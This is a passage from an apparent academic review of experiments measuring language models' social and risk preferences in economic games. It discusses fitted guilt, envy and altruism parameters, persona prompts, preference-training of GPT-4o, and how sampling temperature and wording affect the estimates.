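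In a single round of the trust game, the language models sent about half their points, as people did. As receivers, they returned between 23 and 32 per cent of what they held, compared with 17 per cent for people. Equalising the payoffs would take a return of a third after a transfer of 4 points, 44 per cent after 8 and half after 12. A receiver with a guilt coefficient above 1/2 would return that much, and one with a lower coefficient would return nothing. The models' averages fall between these predictions, so they could come from a mixture of the two types or from a different utility function, as with intermediate gifts in the dictator game.

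The human comparison group, 82 women who had also played a dictator game, was not very consistent either. Those who gave away less than a tenth of the money as dictators later returned 18 per cent in the single-round trust game, and those who gave at least 30 per cent returned 20 per cent. The two groups differed more in how much they sent, with the less generous dictators sending 49 per cent and the more generous 66 per cent.

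Reciprocity should show up when two players meet repeatedly. Over six rounds, human senders increased their next transfer by about 14 points if a receiver returned 10 percentage points more. ChatGPT-4 barely reacted, and Claude reduced its transfer by 2 points. Ou and colleagues then ran a version in which a die roll could end the game early. Bard's repayments rose very slightly with the amount it received in the first version but fell with it in the second. The researchers conclude that the occasional signs of adapting to the other player were probably random. But telling a language model to be selfish or unselfish had a clear effect, two to two and a half times as large as the difference between models.

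The design may have contributed to the instability. Ou and colleagues asked each chatbot to play against itself and to produce the results of five repeated games at a time. Because the chatbot wrote both players' moves, it never had to respond to an independent partner's generosity or meanness. A stronger test would have it respond to moves the experimenter chose.

GPT-4o gave exactly half as a dictator in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but in Xie and colleagues' trust game it tended to return more than was needed to equalize the payoffs. No pair of envy and guilt coefficients is consistent with both behaviors. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, which could explain part of the difference.

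### What a decisive study would measure

None of these experiments measures both coefficients precisely and then checks them in games that depend on them. A decisive study would start by giving a single version of a language model Hedegaard and colleagues' two lists, or something similar. The model's choices would show how much it values another player's payoff when it is ahead and when it is behind, at several prices, and it would not have to guess what the other player will do.

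The researchers would then have the same language model play every role in the other games. In the trust game, they would ask how much it would return for each possible transfer. In the public goods game, they would ask how much it would contribute for each possible contribution by the others, so that its expectations would not affect the answer. Proposers' and senders' choices do depend on what they expect others to do, so the researchers would have to ask the model for those expectations directly. They would describe the model's partners in the same way throughout, because changing a partner from a person to an AI can shift an offer by more than 20 percentage points.

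The payoffs should separate preferences from simple rules. If the sender in the trust game transfers all £10, both a player who hates inequality and one who always gives back half will return £15. If the sender transfers £5 and keeps £5, the first will return £5 and the second £7.50, while someone who repays the investment plus half the profit will return £10. The Danish trust game can also separate a preference for equality from a habit of being nice, which would not lead a player to share in one game and betray trust in the other. A language model with β = 0.6 and no envy should split the pot equally as a dictator but betray the sender's trust in the Danish game, since 7 × 0.6 is less than 5.

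The study would also need several wordings of each game. If a language model's fitted guilt coefficient varied between 0.5 and 0.7 across wordings of the dictator game and was 0.65 in the trust game, the two games would agree to within the variation caused by wording. If it stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 in the dictator game but was 0.2 in the trust game, that would be strong evidence that the preference is specific to the game rather than a stable trait of the language model. Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum prompts show why this comparison is necessary. Without it, a researcher could mistake the effect of one sentence for the effect of a different game.

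## Whether parameters fitted in one setting predict choices in another

Predicting choices in a new setting is stronger evidence of a stable profile than a good fit in the original setting, because the parameters were not fitted to the new choices. Abels and colleagues tested three language models and found that preferences estimated from elicitation tasks did not reliably predict what the models did in strategic games. Parameters fitted in one game did predict choices in another, but the researchers showed this only for models whose prompts told them what to value.

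### Preferences and decision habits

In this study, a player's choices earn money for the player and a partner, and can also help or harm the environment. The utility function is

U = { m · [(1 − a) · own + a · other] − q · |own − other| + e · env } / 10,

where "own" and "other" are the two players' total payoffs and "env" is the total environmental benefit, which is negative for harm. The material weight m says how much money matters, and the altruism weight a is the share of that concern that goes to the partner's payoff. The inequality weight q penalises a gap between the players in either direction, or rewards it if q is negative. The environmental weight is e. Because m, e and the size of q must add up to 1, the weights express relative priorities.

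When choices have no environmental effect, this is Fehr and Schmidt's function in another form, with a guilt coefficient of a + q/m and an envy coefficient of q/m − a. Both coefficients are zero for a selfish player. A player who counts both payoffs equally and ignores the gap between them has a = 0.5 and q = 0, so her guilt coefficient is 0.5 and her envy coefficient is −0.5. The negative envy coefficient means that she likes to see her partner gain even when the partner is already ahead.

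Five more parameters describe how a player gets from values to choices. Precision is the inverse of choice noise. The discount factor says how much weight later rounds get, and another parameter, ω, gives the probability that the player considers only the current round. A repetition bias makes the previous choice more or less likely, and a lapse rate, ε, says how often the player picks at random. There are 11 possible actions in each round, so

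P(action) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_far + ω · P_near] + ε / 11.

P_far and P_near come from the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, plus the repetition bias. An action's score is based on its discounted consequences over all remaining rounds for P_far, and on its consequences in the current round for P_near.

An example shows why Abels and colleagues estimate the preferences and the habits together. Suppose a public goods game lasts two rounds. Each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the player's contribution from the previous round. A token contributed in the first round costs the player 0.4 immediately, but the partner's matching token in the second round brings her 0.8. A selfish player therefore contributes everything in the first round if she looks ahead, and nothing if she considers only the current round.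 An altruist who considers only the current round also contributes everything in the first round if a is above 1/3.

A researcher who assumed that nobody plans ahead would mistake the selfish planner for an altruist. If the researcher instead assumed that everybody plans perfectly, no values of a and q could explain the player who contributes nothing, because contributing makes both players better off and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The second round helps distinguish selfish planning from altruism, because the selfish planner stops contributing then and the altruist continues.

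### Three games with a scripted partner

The researchers used three open-weight models of moderate size: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three social dilemmas lasting one to five rounds, with 10 new tokens each round. One was a public goods game. Another was a collective-risk dilemma, in which both players may lose part of the money they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. The third was a common-pool dilemma, in which players take from a shared resource that regrows but can collapse.

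The partner was a script that followed a rule, such as always contributing five tokens or copying the other player's last move. The prompt stated the rule, so the language models did not have to guess what the partner would do.

For each game, the researchers drew 500 scenarios with different payoffs, lengths, starting inequalities and partner rules. The models played 100 of these scenarios ten times and the rest once. Each prompt described one of 24 personas or, in a control condition, none. In total, the models played about 315,000 games.

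The changing payoffs vary the price of giving, as the estimates require. In the last round of the public goods game, a player who ignores inequality should contribute if

a > (1 − r) / (1 − r + s),

where r is what each token returns to the contributor and s is what it brings the partner. This assumes equal conversion rates for the two players' earnings and nothing environmental at stake. Since r and s both ranged from 0.525 to 0.975, the threshold ranged from 0.025 to 0.475. A player with a = 0.5 would contribute everything in all of these scenarios and a selfish one would never contribute.

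The language models also completed 15 kinds of elicitation task, with 220 choices. These included Fisman and colleagues' budgets and a two-list test like the one Hedegaard and colleagues gave to Danes. In other tasks, the language model chose between an environmental cause and money for itself. The researchers fitted the same utility function to these answers. They kept only precision and lapses from the list of habits, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

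### Kind in the tasks, selfish in the games

Without a persona, all three language models put roughly equal weight on their own and the other person's payoff in the elicitation tasks, but their altruism weight was close to zero in every game. The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings, and the environmental weight was much higher in the tasks than in the games.

The equal weighting in the tasks resembles what Chen, Liu and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's budget choices and what Mei and colleagues found in ChatGPT's games. From these tasks alone, the researchers could have described three language models as altruistic.

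Different weights can lead to the same choice, so Abels and colleagues also checked whether the discrepancy affected predictions. They used the parameters from the elicitation tasks to predict choices in the final round of each game, when planning no longer matters. All three language models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three games. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more and left their partners with much less than predicted.

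Players with an altruism weight near zero did not always make choices that hurt their partners. For example, if extraction in one round of the common-pool game stops being profitable once the two players' combined effort reaches 18, and the partner's effort is 4, a selfish player would choose an effort of 7, and one who counts both payoffs equally would choose 5. The selfish choice reduces the partner's payoff relatively little, because taking too much lowers everybody's returns. In the collective-risk game, a selfish player may also contribute enough to protect both players' money. Selfishness is easier to see in the public goods game, because contributing in the last round never raises a player's own payoff.

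The discrepancy is hard to explain with a single preference that applies everywhere, but the two settings also differed in ways that a stable preference could take into account. The other person was a passive recipient in the tasks but a player in the games, who followed a published rule and so might have seemed like a computer program. Araujo and Uhlig found that some language models treat people and AIs very differently. The environmental outcomes also differed, since money in the tasks went to a non-profit organisation or paid to retire European emission permits, while the environment in the games was a score in invented units.

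Another possibility is that harder problems lead language models to calculate, and the calculation they have learned best is how to maximise their own payoff. Abels and colleagues cite *Prosocial When Simple and Cold-Hearted When Complex* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025), on how task difficulty shapes language models' behaviour, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), on a gap between the models' utility and behaviour.

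*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. The three larger language models it tested always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step first, with the same payoffs, Llama-70B stopped cooperating and Qwen-32B cooperated much less on average. If reasoning has the same effect elsewhere, an altruism weight fitted to direct answers will overestimate how generous a language model is when it reasons step by step.

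### Transfer between games

The persona prompts let Abels and colleagues compare the estimates with known targets. In one prompt, for example, they told the language model that its "priority is to improve other people's material outcomes" and that its own payoff did not matter. This corresponds to a = 1, m = 1 and zero for the other weights. Of the 24 personas, 23 had numerical targets like these, and the last was indifferent to everything. The prompts described the priorities in words and did not include the numbers.

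The table compares some of the targets with the average estimates:

| Weight and target | Estimate from the games | Estimate from the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism, 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality, −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality, −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality, 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material, 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material, 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material, 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
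| Environment, 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment, 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The language models clearly distinguished a selfish persona from a selfless one, but they were less exact when a persona had to balance several priorities. Personas with material weights of a third and a half produced almost the same estimate in the games. The estimated environmental weight also differed widely between games, which the average obscures. For the persona that cared only about the environment, it was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

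To test transfer, the researchers applied the preferences and habits fitted in one game to the rules of another and predicted the language model's choices there. They compared these predictions with those of an imaginary player who perfectly pursued the persona's stated priorities. The fitted parameters predicted the model's choice correctly more often in most comparisons. They did only modestly worse when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game and when predicting Muse's public goods contributions from its common-pool choices. Observing a model with a persona in one game was therefore about as useful for predicting its choices in another as knowing its instructions.

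The transferred parameters had a far bigger advantage when the researchers scored the probabilities, but that comparison is unfair to the imaginary player, whose precision of 10,000 makes its choices almost certain. If a purely selfish persona makes a choice that earns one token less than the best option, the prediction gives that choice a log-likelihood of about −1,000. Guessing at random among the 11 actions would give −2.4. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this near-certainty explains most of the advantage in likelihood.

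Another of their scores measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual choice, and the transferred parameters did better on it in every comparison. This score also penalises unjustified certainty, though less severely. Suppose a language model contributes 0 half the time and 10 the other half. A forecast that is certain of 0 has an average error of 0.5, and a forecast of equal chances has an error of 0.25, although neither is right about the action more than half the time. The count of correct predictions is therefore the most informative comparison.

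A fairer baseline would combine the stated priorities with realistic habits. Abels and colleagues included one when they predicted choices in new scenarios within the same game. They fixed the preferences at the persona's targets and estimated only the habits. This version predicted less well than the full fit, so estimating how the preferences departed from the instructions improved prediction, at least within a game. The transfer test has no such baseline, so it cannot show how much of its success comes from carrying over the preferences and how much from the habits.

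Success also depended on the pair of games. Parameters from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for both of the other games. Parameters from the common-pool game did not work as well in the public goods game. For all three language models, they predicted the overall payoffs in that game less accurately than the imaginary player did.

### The role of the persona

The transfer scores are averages over the 23 personas with targets and exclude the control condition. A language model that reads the same description of its priorities before every game can behave consistently by following that description. This consistency is useful, especially to someone who wants an AI agent to represent a person's interests, but it doesn't show that the model has a stable preference of its own.

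The personas also make high correlations between games easier to obtain. Their target preferences range from complete selfishness to complete selflessness, and from wanting equality to wanting inequality, so the personas will fall in a similar order in every game even if the language model follows the instructions only roughly.

For the inequality weight, the estimates from different games generally agreed more closely with each other than with the targets. Some of the language models' departures from their instructions therefore recurred across games, which is harder to attribute to the instructions themselves. These departures might reflect an underlying preference that the persona did not fully replace, or a consistent reading of the prompt. The data can't distinguish these possibilities because each persona had only one wording.

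If preferences are regular only within a given context, the persona is part of that context, and the transfer result means that the context can stay the same while the game changes. In the control condition, altruism was near zero in all three games, which weakly suggests the same regularity without a persona. But a language model that only tried to maximise its own payoff in each game would also show zero altruism, and the environmental weights still differed between games.

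Abels and colleagues list several limits. They tested only short games with scripted partners whose rules were available to the language models. They used a single wording for each game and persona, so it is unknown how much rephrasing would change the estimates. Fitting preferences and habits together may not separate them correctly, and leaving a motive out of the utility function can distort the weights on the others.

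### How beliefs can pass for preferences

Most studies do not tell a language model how its partner will behave, so it must form an expectation. A researcher who misjudges that expectation will also misjudge the model's preferences. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, show how large the error can be. They asked GPT-4o for its choices and expectations in six versions each of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game, in 50 sessions. They compared its answers with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger.

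In these trust games, both players get 30 points if the sender does not trust the receiver. If the sender does, the receiver can share the gains equally or keep most of the money. The "break-even" column below gives the chance of sharing at which a selfish sender is indifferent:

| Sender's points if receiver shares / keeps | Break-even chance | People expected | GPT-4o expected | People who trusted | GPT-4o trusted |
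|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 | 33% | 23% | 60% | 44% | 94% |
| 50 / 10 | 50% | 19% | 60% | 18% | 98% |
| 60 / 20 | 25% | 30% | 66% | 56% | 100% |
| 60 / 10 | 40% | 24% | 65% | 35% | 94% |
| 70 / 20 | 20% | 42% | 66% | 62% | 100% |
| 70 / 10 | 33% | 31% | 66% | 46% | 98% |

An entirely selfish sender with GPT-4o's average expectations would trust the receiver in all six games, but one with people's expectations would trust in only two. A researcher who wrongly assumed that GPT-4o shared people's expectations would therefore need altruism to explain its trust in the other four. In the second game, this wrong assumption alone would lead the researcher to infer an altruism weight of at least 0.19.

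The same problem arises over repeated rounds. People usually start a public goods game by contributing about half their money, then contribute less in later rounds. A language model whose contributions stay level could be more altruistic, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that the model never revises its belief about the other players as the game reveals their behaviour.

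Selfish-looking choices are also ambiguous. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) argues that a language model is not necessarily thinking strategically when it makes the choice game theory recommends for perfectly rational players. A different choice may be better if the model expects its opponent to reason less deeply.

Researchers can fix beliefs by using scripted partners, as Abels and colleagues did, ask for them, as Lu and colleagues did, or estimate them from choices. According to Abels and colleagues, Xu, Duan and others estimated what language models assume about their opponents' reasoning in simple one-shot games in *Escaping the Nash Trap* (2026). But beliefs and preferences are hard to separate when both are estimated from the same choices. In the trust games above, for example, optimism and generosity predict the same decision.

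The simplest solution is to examine choices that don't depend on beliefs, such as those of a receiver who already has the money. GPT-4o shared in 95 per cent of cases and returned cooperation in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, though both choices reduced its payoff. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, it would do so in all 12 versions only if its guilt coefficient were above 0.56. Lu and colleagues estimate 0.61, so mistaken expectations can't explain all of GPT-4o's apparent generosity.

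They also report that the model's choices hardly changed with the payoffs and suggest that it may follow a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. The second-mover choices don't establish this, because the guilt coefficient needed to cooperate ranged from 0.08 to 0.56 across the 12 versions, and a player with a coefficient of 0.61 would cooperate in all of them. A few versions requiring a coefficient of 0.7 or 0.8 would have distinguished such a player from one who follows a rule.

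### Training a known preference into a language model

When researchers estimate a language model's preference in two games and get different answers, they can't check either estimate against the model's true preference. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-4o on choices generated by a utility function they had chosen. Every training example was a sequential prisoner's dilemma. If GPT-4o had learned the utility function, it should also have followed it in trust and ultimatum games.

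They trained two versions, with 400 examples each. One set of examples maximised the player's own expected payoff. The other used a Kantian utility function, named after the philosopher's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everybody to follow:

U = (1 − κ) · (expected payoff) + κ · (payoff if the other player acted the same way).

The moral weight κ was 0.5. The examples included the calculations as well as the final choices.

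These are the average rates for three choices that do not require a player to predict anything, in per cent:

| Choice | What a selfish player does | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Never | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Shares in the trust game | Never | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Accepts an unequal ultimatum offer | Always | 92 | 56 | 49 |

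The selfish version behaved exactly as a selfish player would in the game it was trained on. In the trust game, it still shared more than half the time, and it shared more often when it stood to gain more by keeping the money. In the ultimatum game, it never accepted 15 points out of 100, although a selfish player would, because rejecting the offer left it with only 10. The original GPT-4o, without the selfishness training, accepted the same offer 54 per cent of the time.

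The Kantian version also made choices that its utility function does not predict. It accepted an offer of 15 points only 2 per cent of the time, although Lu and colleagues state that a Kantian player accepts any offer. In one trust game, sharing gave each player 50 points, while keeping the money gave the sender 10 and the receiver 90. The Kantian version shared every time, even though the total is 100 either way, so sharing leaves the moral term unchanged and lowers the selfish term.

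Lu and colleagues then estimated the parameters of both versions from all three games, using a function that also included guilt and envy. The Kantian version's moral weight was 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5, but its guilt coefficient was 0.44 instead of zero. The selfish version had a guilt coefficient of 0.22 and a moral weight of 0.17, when both should have been zero. The original GPT-4o had a guilt coefficient of 0.61 and a moral weight of 0.05. Training therefore moved guilt toward zero in both versions, but it also raised the selfish version's moral weight, which should have fallen.

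The player's beliefs about its partner may have contributed to this last error. The moral term is the payoff the player would get if the partner acted exactly as the player does. If the player already expects the partner to act that way, this term equals the ordinary expected payoff, and κ cannot be estimated from the choices. The researchers mention this possibility, along with the small amount of training data.

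Lu and colleagues also tested the trained versions outside these games. In one scenario, the language model had to imagine sitting in a self-driving car that could kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy a car that would save the most lives at 87.5 out of 100 when the other passenger was a co-worker and at 20 when the other passenger was a relative. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with self-interest under changing stakes. But the language model itself would die in both cases, and a player who maximises only its own payoff has no reason to care who else is in the car. In both cases, the selfish version also preferred this car to one that protected its passengers.

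In a pricing simulation, two sellers repeatedly set prices. The competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximised their joint profit was 1.93. Kantian sellers should consider what they would earn if both charged the same price, which pushes them towards the higher figure. In a single round, two Kantian sellers with κ at 0.5 who correctly anticipated each other would each charge about 1.71. When the prompt encouraged competition, however, the Kantian version often charged slightly less than 1.47, although the utility function predicts a price above that.

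In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose using this kind of training and measurement to certify AI systems. They rightly insist that a behavioural profile must predict more than the games used to estimate it. As evidence that trained preferences might carry over, they cite improvements on safety tests, including a rise from 0.22 to 0.84 in the Kantian version's resistance to prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. These improvements show that the training had effects well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. They don't show that the fitted parameters predict behaviour there, because a utility function over two players' payoffs implies nothing about how a language model should respond to such a prompt.

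The study also suggests that results from one language model may not apply to another. With the same prompts, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, apart from accepting ultimatum offers, and predicted little cooperation from others, although no one had trained them on these games to be selfish. GPT-4o remained highly cooperative even when instructed to be self-interested. The personas that worked well for Abels and colleagues' newer language models might therefore have produced much weaker transfer in GPT-4o.

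### Predicting choices in games drawn at random

Testing transfer between two or three hand-picked games does not show whether the result would hold for others. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) offer a way to test this, although they aimed to predict people's choices rather than measure a language model's own preferences.

The researchers started with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who requests exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus, so the best request depends on how far ahead a player expects the other to think. The researchers wrote prompts that gave GPT-4o different depths of strategic reasoning, and chose the mixture of prompts that best reproduced fewer than 200 human answers.

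They also tried prompts with no basis in theory, such as historical figures, personality types and instructions to pick particular numbers. Some matched the human answers in one version of the game but failed in others. In the paper's example, an instruction to offer between $6 and $9 at random may perfectly reproduce people's gifts from $20, but it cannot be followed when there is only $5 to divide. An instruction to be self-interested but fair can apply to both amounts. A utility function has the same advantage over a list of past choices, provided the language model's behaviour follows it.

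For the main test, Manning and Horton defined a population of 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the mixture of prompts gave people's choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave them without special instructions, 1.38 times the probability under standard game theory, and 1.48 times the probability under an established model of limited strategic reasoning. Random sampling let the researchers calculate how well the result should hold for the whole population of games.

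The same design would work for a language model's own social preferences. A researcher could define thousands of sharing, trust and punishment games with different payoffs, fit envy and guilt parameters to the model's choices in a handful of them, and predict its choices in a random sample of the rest. The comparison should include simple rules, such as always splitting equally or always taking the most money, because a utility function that predicts no better than those rules adds nothing. The experiment should also include a condition without a persona, so that the predictions test the model's own preferences rather than its ability to follow a description.

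## Whether estimates survive resampling, temperature and a change of version

Estimates of a stable preference should survive resampling and a change of sampling temperature. A new version of the model is a harder case, because its developer has changed the weights and may have changed the preference too. Researchers often misjudge what resampling can show, even though it looks like the easiest of the three tests.

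### What counts as an independent observation

When two hundred people each play a dictator game once, they are a sample from a population, so a researcher can use their average gift to learn about other people in that population. If the researcher instead gives one language model the same prompt two hundred times, every answer is drawn from the same probability distribution. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of that distribution, but no evidence about other models or about how the same model would respond to a different wording.

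Suppose a language model splits the money equally in 60 per cent of its answers to one prompt and keeps everything in the rest. With 200 answers, the standard error of that rate is 3.5 percentage points, and with 20,000 it is 0.35. Now suppose the rate varies between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation s. If the researcher uses W wordings and collects n answers to each, the standard error of the average over all such wordings is

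√[ s² / W + d / (nW) ],

where d is the average variance of the answers within a wording. With s at 20 points, 200 answers to one wording leave a standard error of about 20 points, and a million answers would hardly reduce it. Twenty answers to each of ten wordings bring it down to 7 points.

Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 to advise someone dividing €10 with another person. On average it suggested giving €6.44 in a dictator game and offering €4.13 in an ultimatum game. The t-statistic for this difference is 181, so large because the test treats about 60,000 answers as independent. The answers came from only 20 prompts, ten for each game, which varied the description of the person seeking advice. The averages for these prompts clearly differ, but another explanation of the rules might have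 reversed the difference. GPT-3.5 also misunderstood the ultimatum game. When asked what a proposer has after a rejection, it answered €10 instead of nothing.

Buchanan and Foster avoid sampling by reading the scores for the answers "A" and "B" directly from open-weight language models, in a task about risk. Each question offers two portfolios, and the utility function is

V = μ − γ(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. The parameter γ is risk aversion. The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with guilt. The log-odds of choosing A over B should equal κ times the difference in utility, where κ is the inverse of choice noise at temperature 1. A regression over many pairs of portfolios gives both κ and γ.

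Running the same questions again would produce identical scores, so the standard errors in this regression do not measure sampling variation. They reflect how far the scores depart from the utility function. It is more informative to change the questions or the wording, and the paper does both. The table shows γ multiplied by 1,000:

| Language model | Main version | New pairs of portfolios | Compact wording | Neutral wording | Reasoning first |
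|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.5 |

New portfolios changed γ by at most 12 per cent. Rewording the question changed it much more for some language models. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 9.1 to 0.2, a gap roughly 20 times its standard error, while the estimate for Gemma 4 was much steadier. A chooser with γ above 7.6 on the table's scale prefers a portfolio returning 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 to one returning 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The main estimate for Llama 3.1 8B therefore predicts the safer portfolio, and the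 estimates from the other two wordings predict the riskier one.

Choice noise was less stable than risk aversion even when the wording stayed the same. With the new portfolios, κ rose by 7 to 47 per cent across all seven language models. A noise estimate from one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another set.

The same method would work for guilt. In the modified dictator game, where the alternative to an equal split is £20 for the chooser and nothing for the other player, Fehr and Schmidt's function puts the log-odds of choosing £x each at

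(x − 20 + 20β) / λ.

A researcher could read the log-odds at all 21 splits, average them over the two orders of the options, and fit a line to the averages. The line's slope is 1/λ, and it crosses zero at x = 20(1 − β). This requires 42 prompts and no repeated sampling.

### What temperature should do to the parameters

Temperature offers a test with an exact prediction. Let u_k be the score a language model gives to the token for answer k. If a utility function describes its choices perfectly at temperature 1, then u_k = v_k/λ + c, where v_k is the utility of the answer and c is the same for every answer. At temperature T, the sampler divides every score by T and c cancels out, so

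P(k) = exp(u_k / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T) = exp(v_k / (λT)) / Σ_j exp(v_j / (λT)).

The fitted noise should therefore be λT, twice as high at temperature 2 as at temperature 1, with α and β unchanged. This relation is exact only if the answer is a single token. If an amount takes two tokens, the sampler applies the temperature to each one separately.

Researchers who hold λ fixed can mistake this effect for a change in preferences. For example, if a language model in a dictator game has β = 0.8, and λ = 1 at temperature 1, the ratio (2β − 1)/λ is 1.2 at temperature 0.5, 0.6 at temperature 1 and 0.3 at temperature 2. A researcher who assumes λ = 1 at all three temperatures will estimate the guilt coefficient β as 1.1, 0.8 and 0.65, and might conclude that higher temperatures make the model less averse to being ahead.

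Passing the test is weak evidence of a social preference. The derivation only requires that a utility function fit the scores, and sampling from those scores then produces choices that pass. A language model that favoured option A for no reason would pass just as easily, because the utility function could include a term for option A instead of one for guilt.

Failing the temperature test is more informative than passing it, because failure shows that the utility function is wrong. Suppose a language model with £10 to divide gives £5 in 40 per cent of its answers at temperature 1, and nothing, £1 and £2 in 20 per cent each. The average gift is £2.60. When no gift exceeds half, fitting Fehr and Schmidt's function with high envy gives a β above 1/2 if the average is above £2.50, and below 1/2 otherwise. At temperature 2, the share of £5 gifts falls to 32 per cent and the average to £2.28, so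 the fitted β drops below 1/2. The estimate moves even though the scores inside the language model haven't changed, because no values of α and β could produce this pattern of gifts.

If the language model reasons before it answers, the prediction no longer holds, because the probability of an answer becomes a sum over every text the language model might write first:

P(k) = Σ_r P(reasoning r) · P(k given r).

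Temperature can change the estimated preferences even when the weights and the prompt stay the same. For example, the first word of a language model's reasoning might determine its answer. Six possible words, each with a probability of 10 per cent, lead to an equal split, and a seventh, with a probability of 40 per cent, leads to keeping everything. At temperature 1, the model would split equally 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the seventh word becomes more likely and the other six less likely, so the rate of equal splits would fall to 27 per cent, and fitted guilt would drop from above 1/2 to below it.

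Buchanan and Foster provide some evidence that reasoning affects more than the noise in a model's choices. When they asked four language models to explain themselves before choosing, κ rose for all four, meaning their choices became less noisy. γ also changed, falling for two models and rising for the other two (last column of the table above).

Long answers also vary between samples. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long responses to each question at temperature 0.9 and compared the value preferences they implied. These preferences were more consistent in everyday moral dilemmas than on broad social questions, and more consistent after alignment training than before it.

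### The published evidence on temperature

No published study appears to have tested both whether the parameters of a social-preference function stay the same across temperatures and whether the noise rescales. Many studies, including *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, use only one temperature. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's average parameters did not change significantly with temperature, but this result doesn't show whether the noise rescaled. Buchanan and Foster recommend re-estimating at several temperatures to check that risk aversion stays the same and noise rescales, but they sampled all their answers from closed models at temperature 1.

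*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested a different kind of preference, asking Llama 3.3 70B to compare 15 countries on six traits in five contexts, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Reassuringly, changing the temperature significantly altered at most 10 per cent of the results, while changing the context altered 37 per cent. The rankings of countries at different temperatures had an average correlation of at least 0.976. But a ranking can stay the same even if the strength of the preferences changes, so this test is easier to pass than a test of fitted parameters.

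The study of GPT-3.5's advice comes closest to a quantitative test in a sharing game, because Schmidt and colleagues ran every prompt at three temperatures. The rejection rates below are calculated from their regression, for a person whose age and gender the prompt left out. The last column takes the log-odds at temperature 1 and divides them by T:

| Temperature | Advised dictator gift | Advised ultimatum offer | Advice to reject €1 of €10 | Predicted from temperature 1 |
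|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €6.57 | €3.84 | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| 1 | €6.45 | €4.16 | 3.7% | |
| 1.5 | €6.30 | €4.40 | 9.7% | 10.2% |

The predictions are close. Schmidt and colleagues describe the low-temperature advice as cold and self-interested and the high-temperature advice as retaliatory, but they note that noisier sampling could produce the same pattern. The calculation supports the noise explanation. A responder with an envy coefficient above 1/8 would reject an offer of €1 more than half the time at any temperature, and GPT-3.5 never came near that rate. Its estimated envy would therefore be low at all three settings, with more noise at the higher ones.

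The gifts and offers fit the same explanation. As the temperature rises, the average gift in the dictator game falls towards €5, the middle of the scale, while the average offer in the ultimatum game rises towards it. A researcher who studied only one of the games would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about how temperature affects GPT-3.5's generosity from a researcher who studied only the other.

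The prediction is less accurate in another of the study's games, where nobody has made an offer and the person chooses between €1 for themselves and €9 for the other player, or nothing for both. The regression implies that GPT-3.5 advised destroying the money 0.7 per cent of the time at temperature 1. From that rate, the rule predicts 3.6 per cent at temperature 1.5, but the regression gives 1.1 per cent. A linear regression can misstate rates this close to zero, so telling whether the rule fails would require the raw counts.

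### Answers with two peaks

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran 10,000 dictator games on each of ten language models. Most of the models usually gave either nothing or half, whereas human gifts are more spread out.

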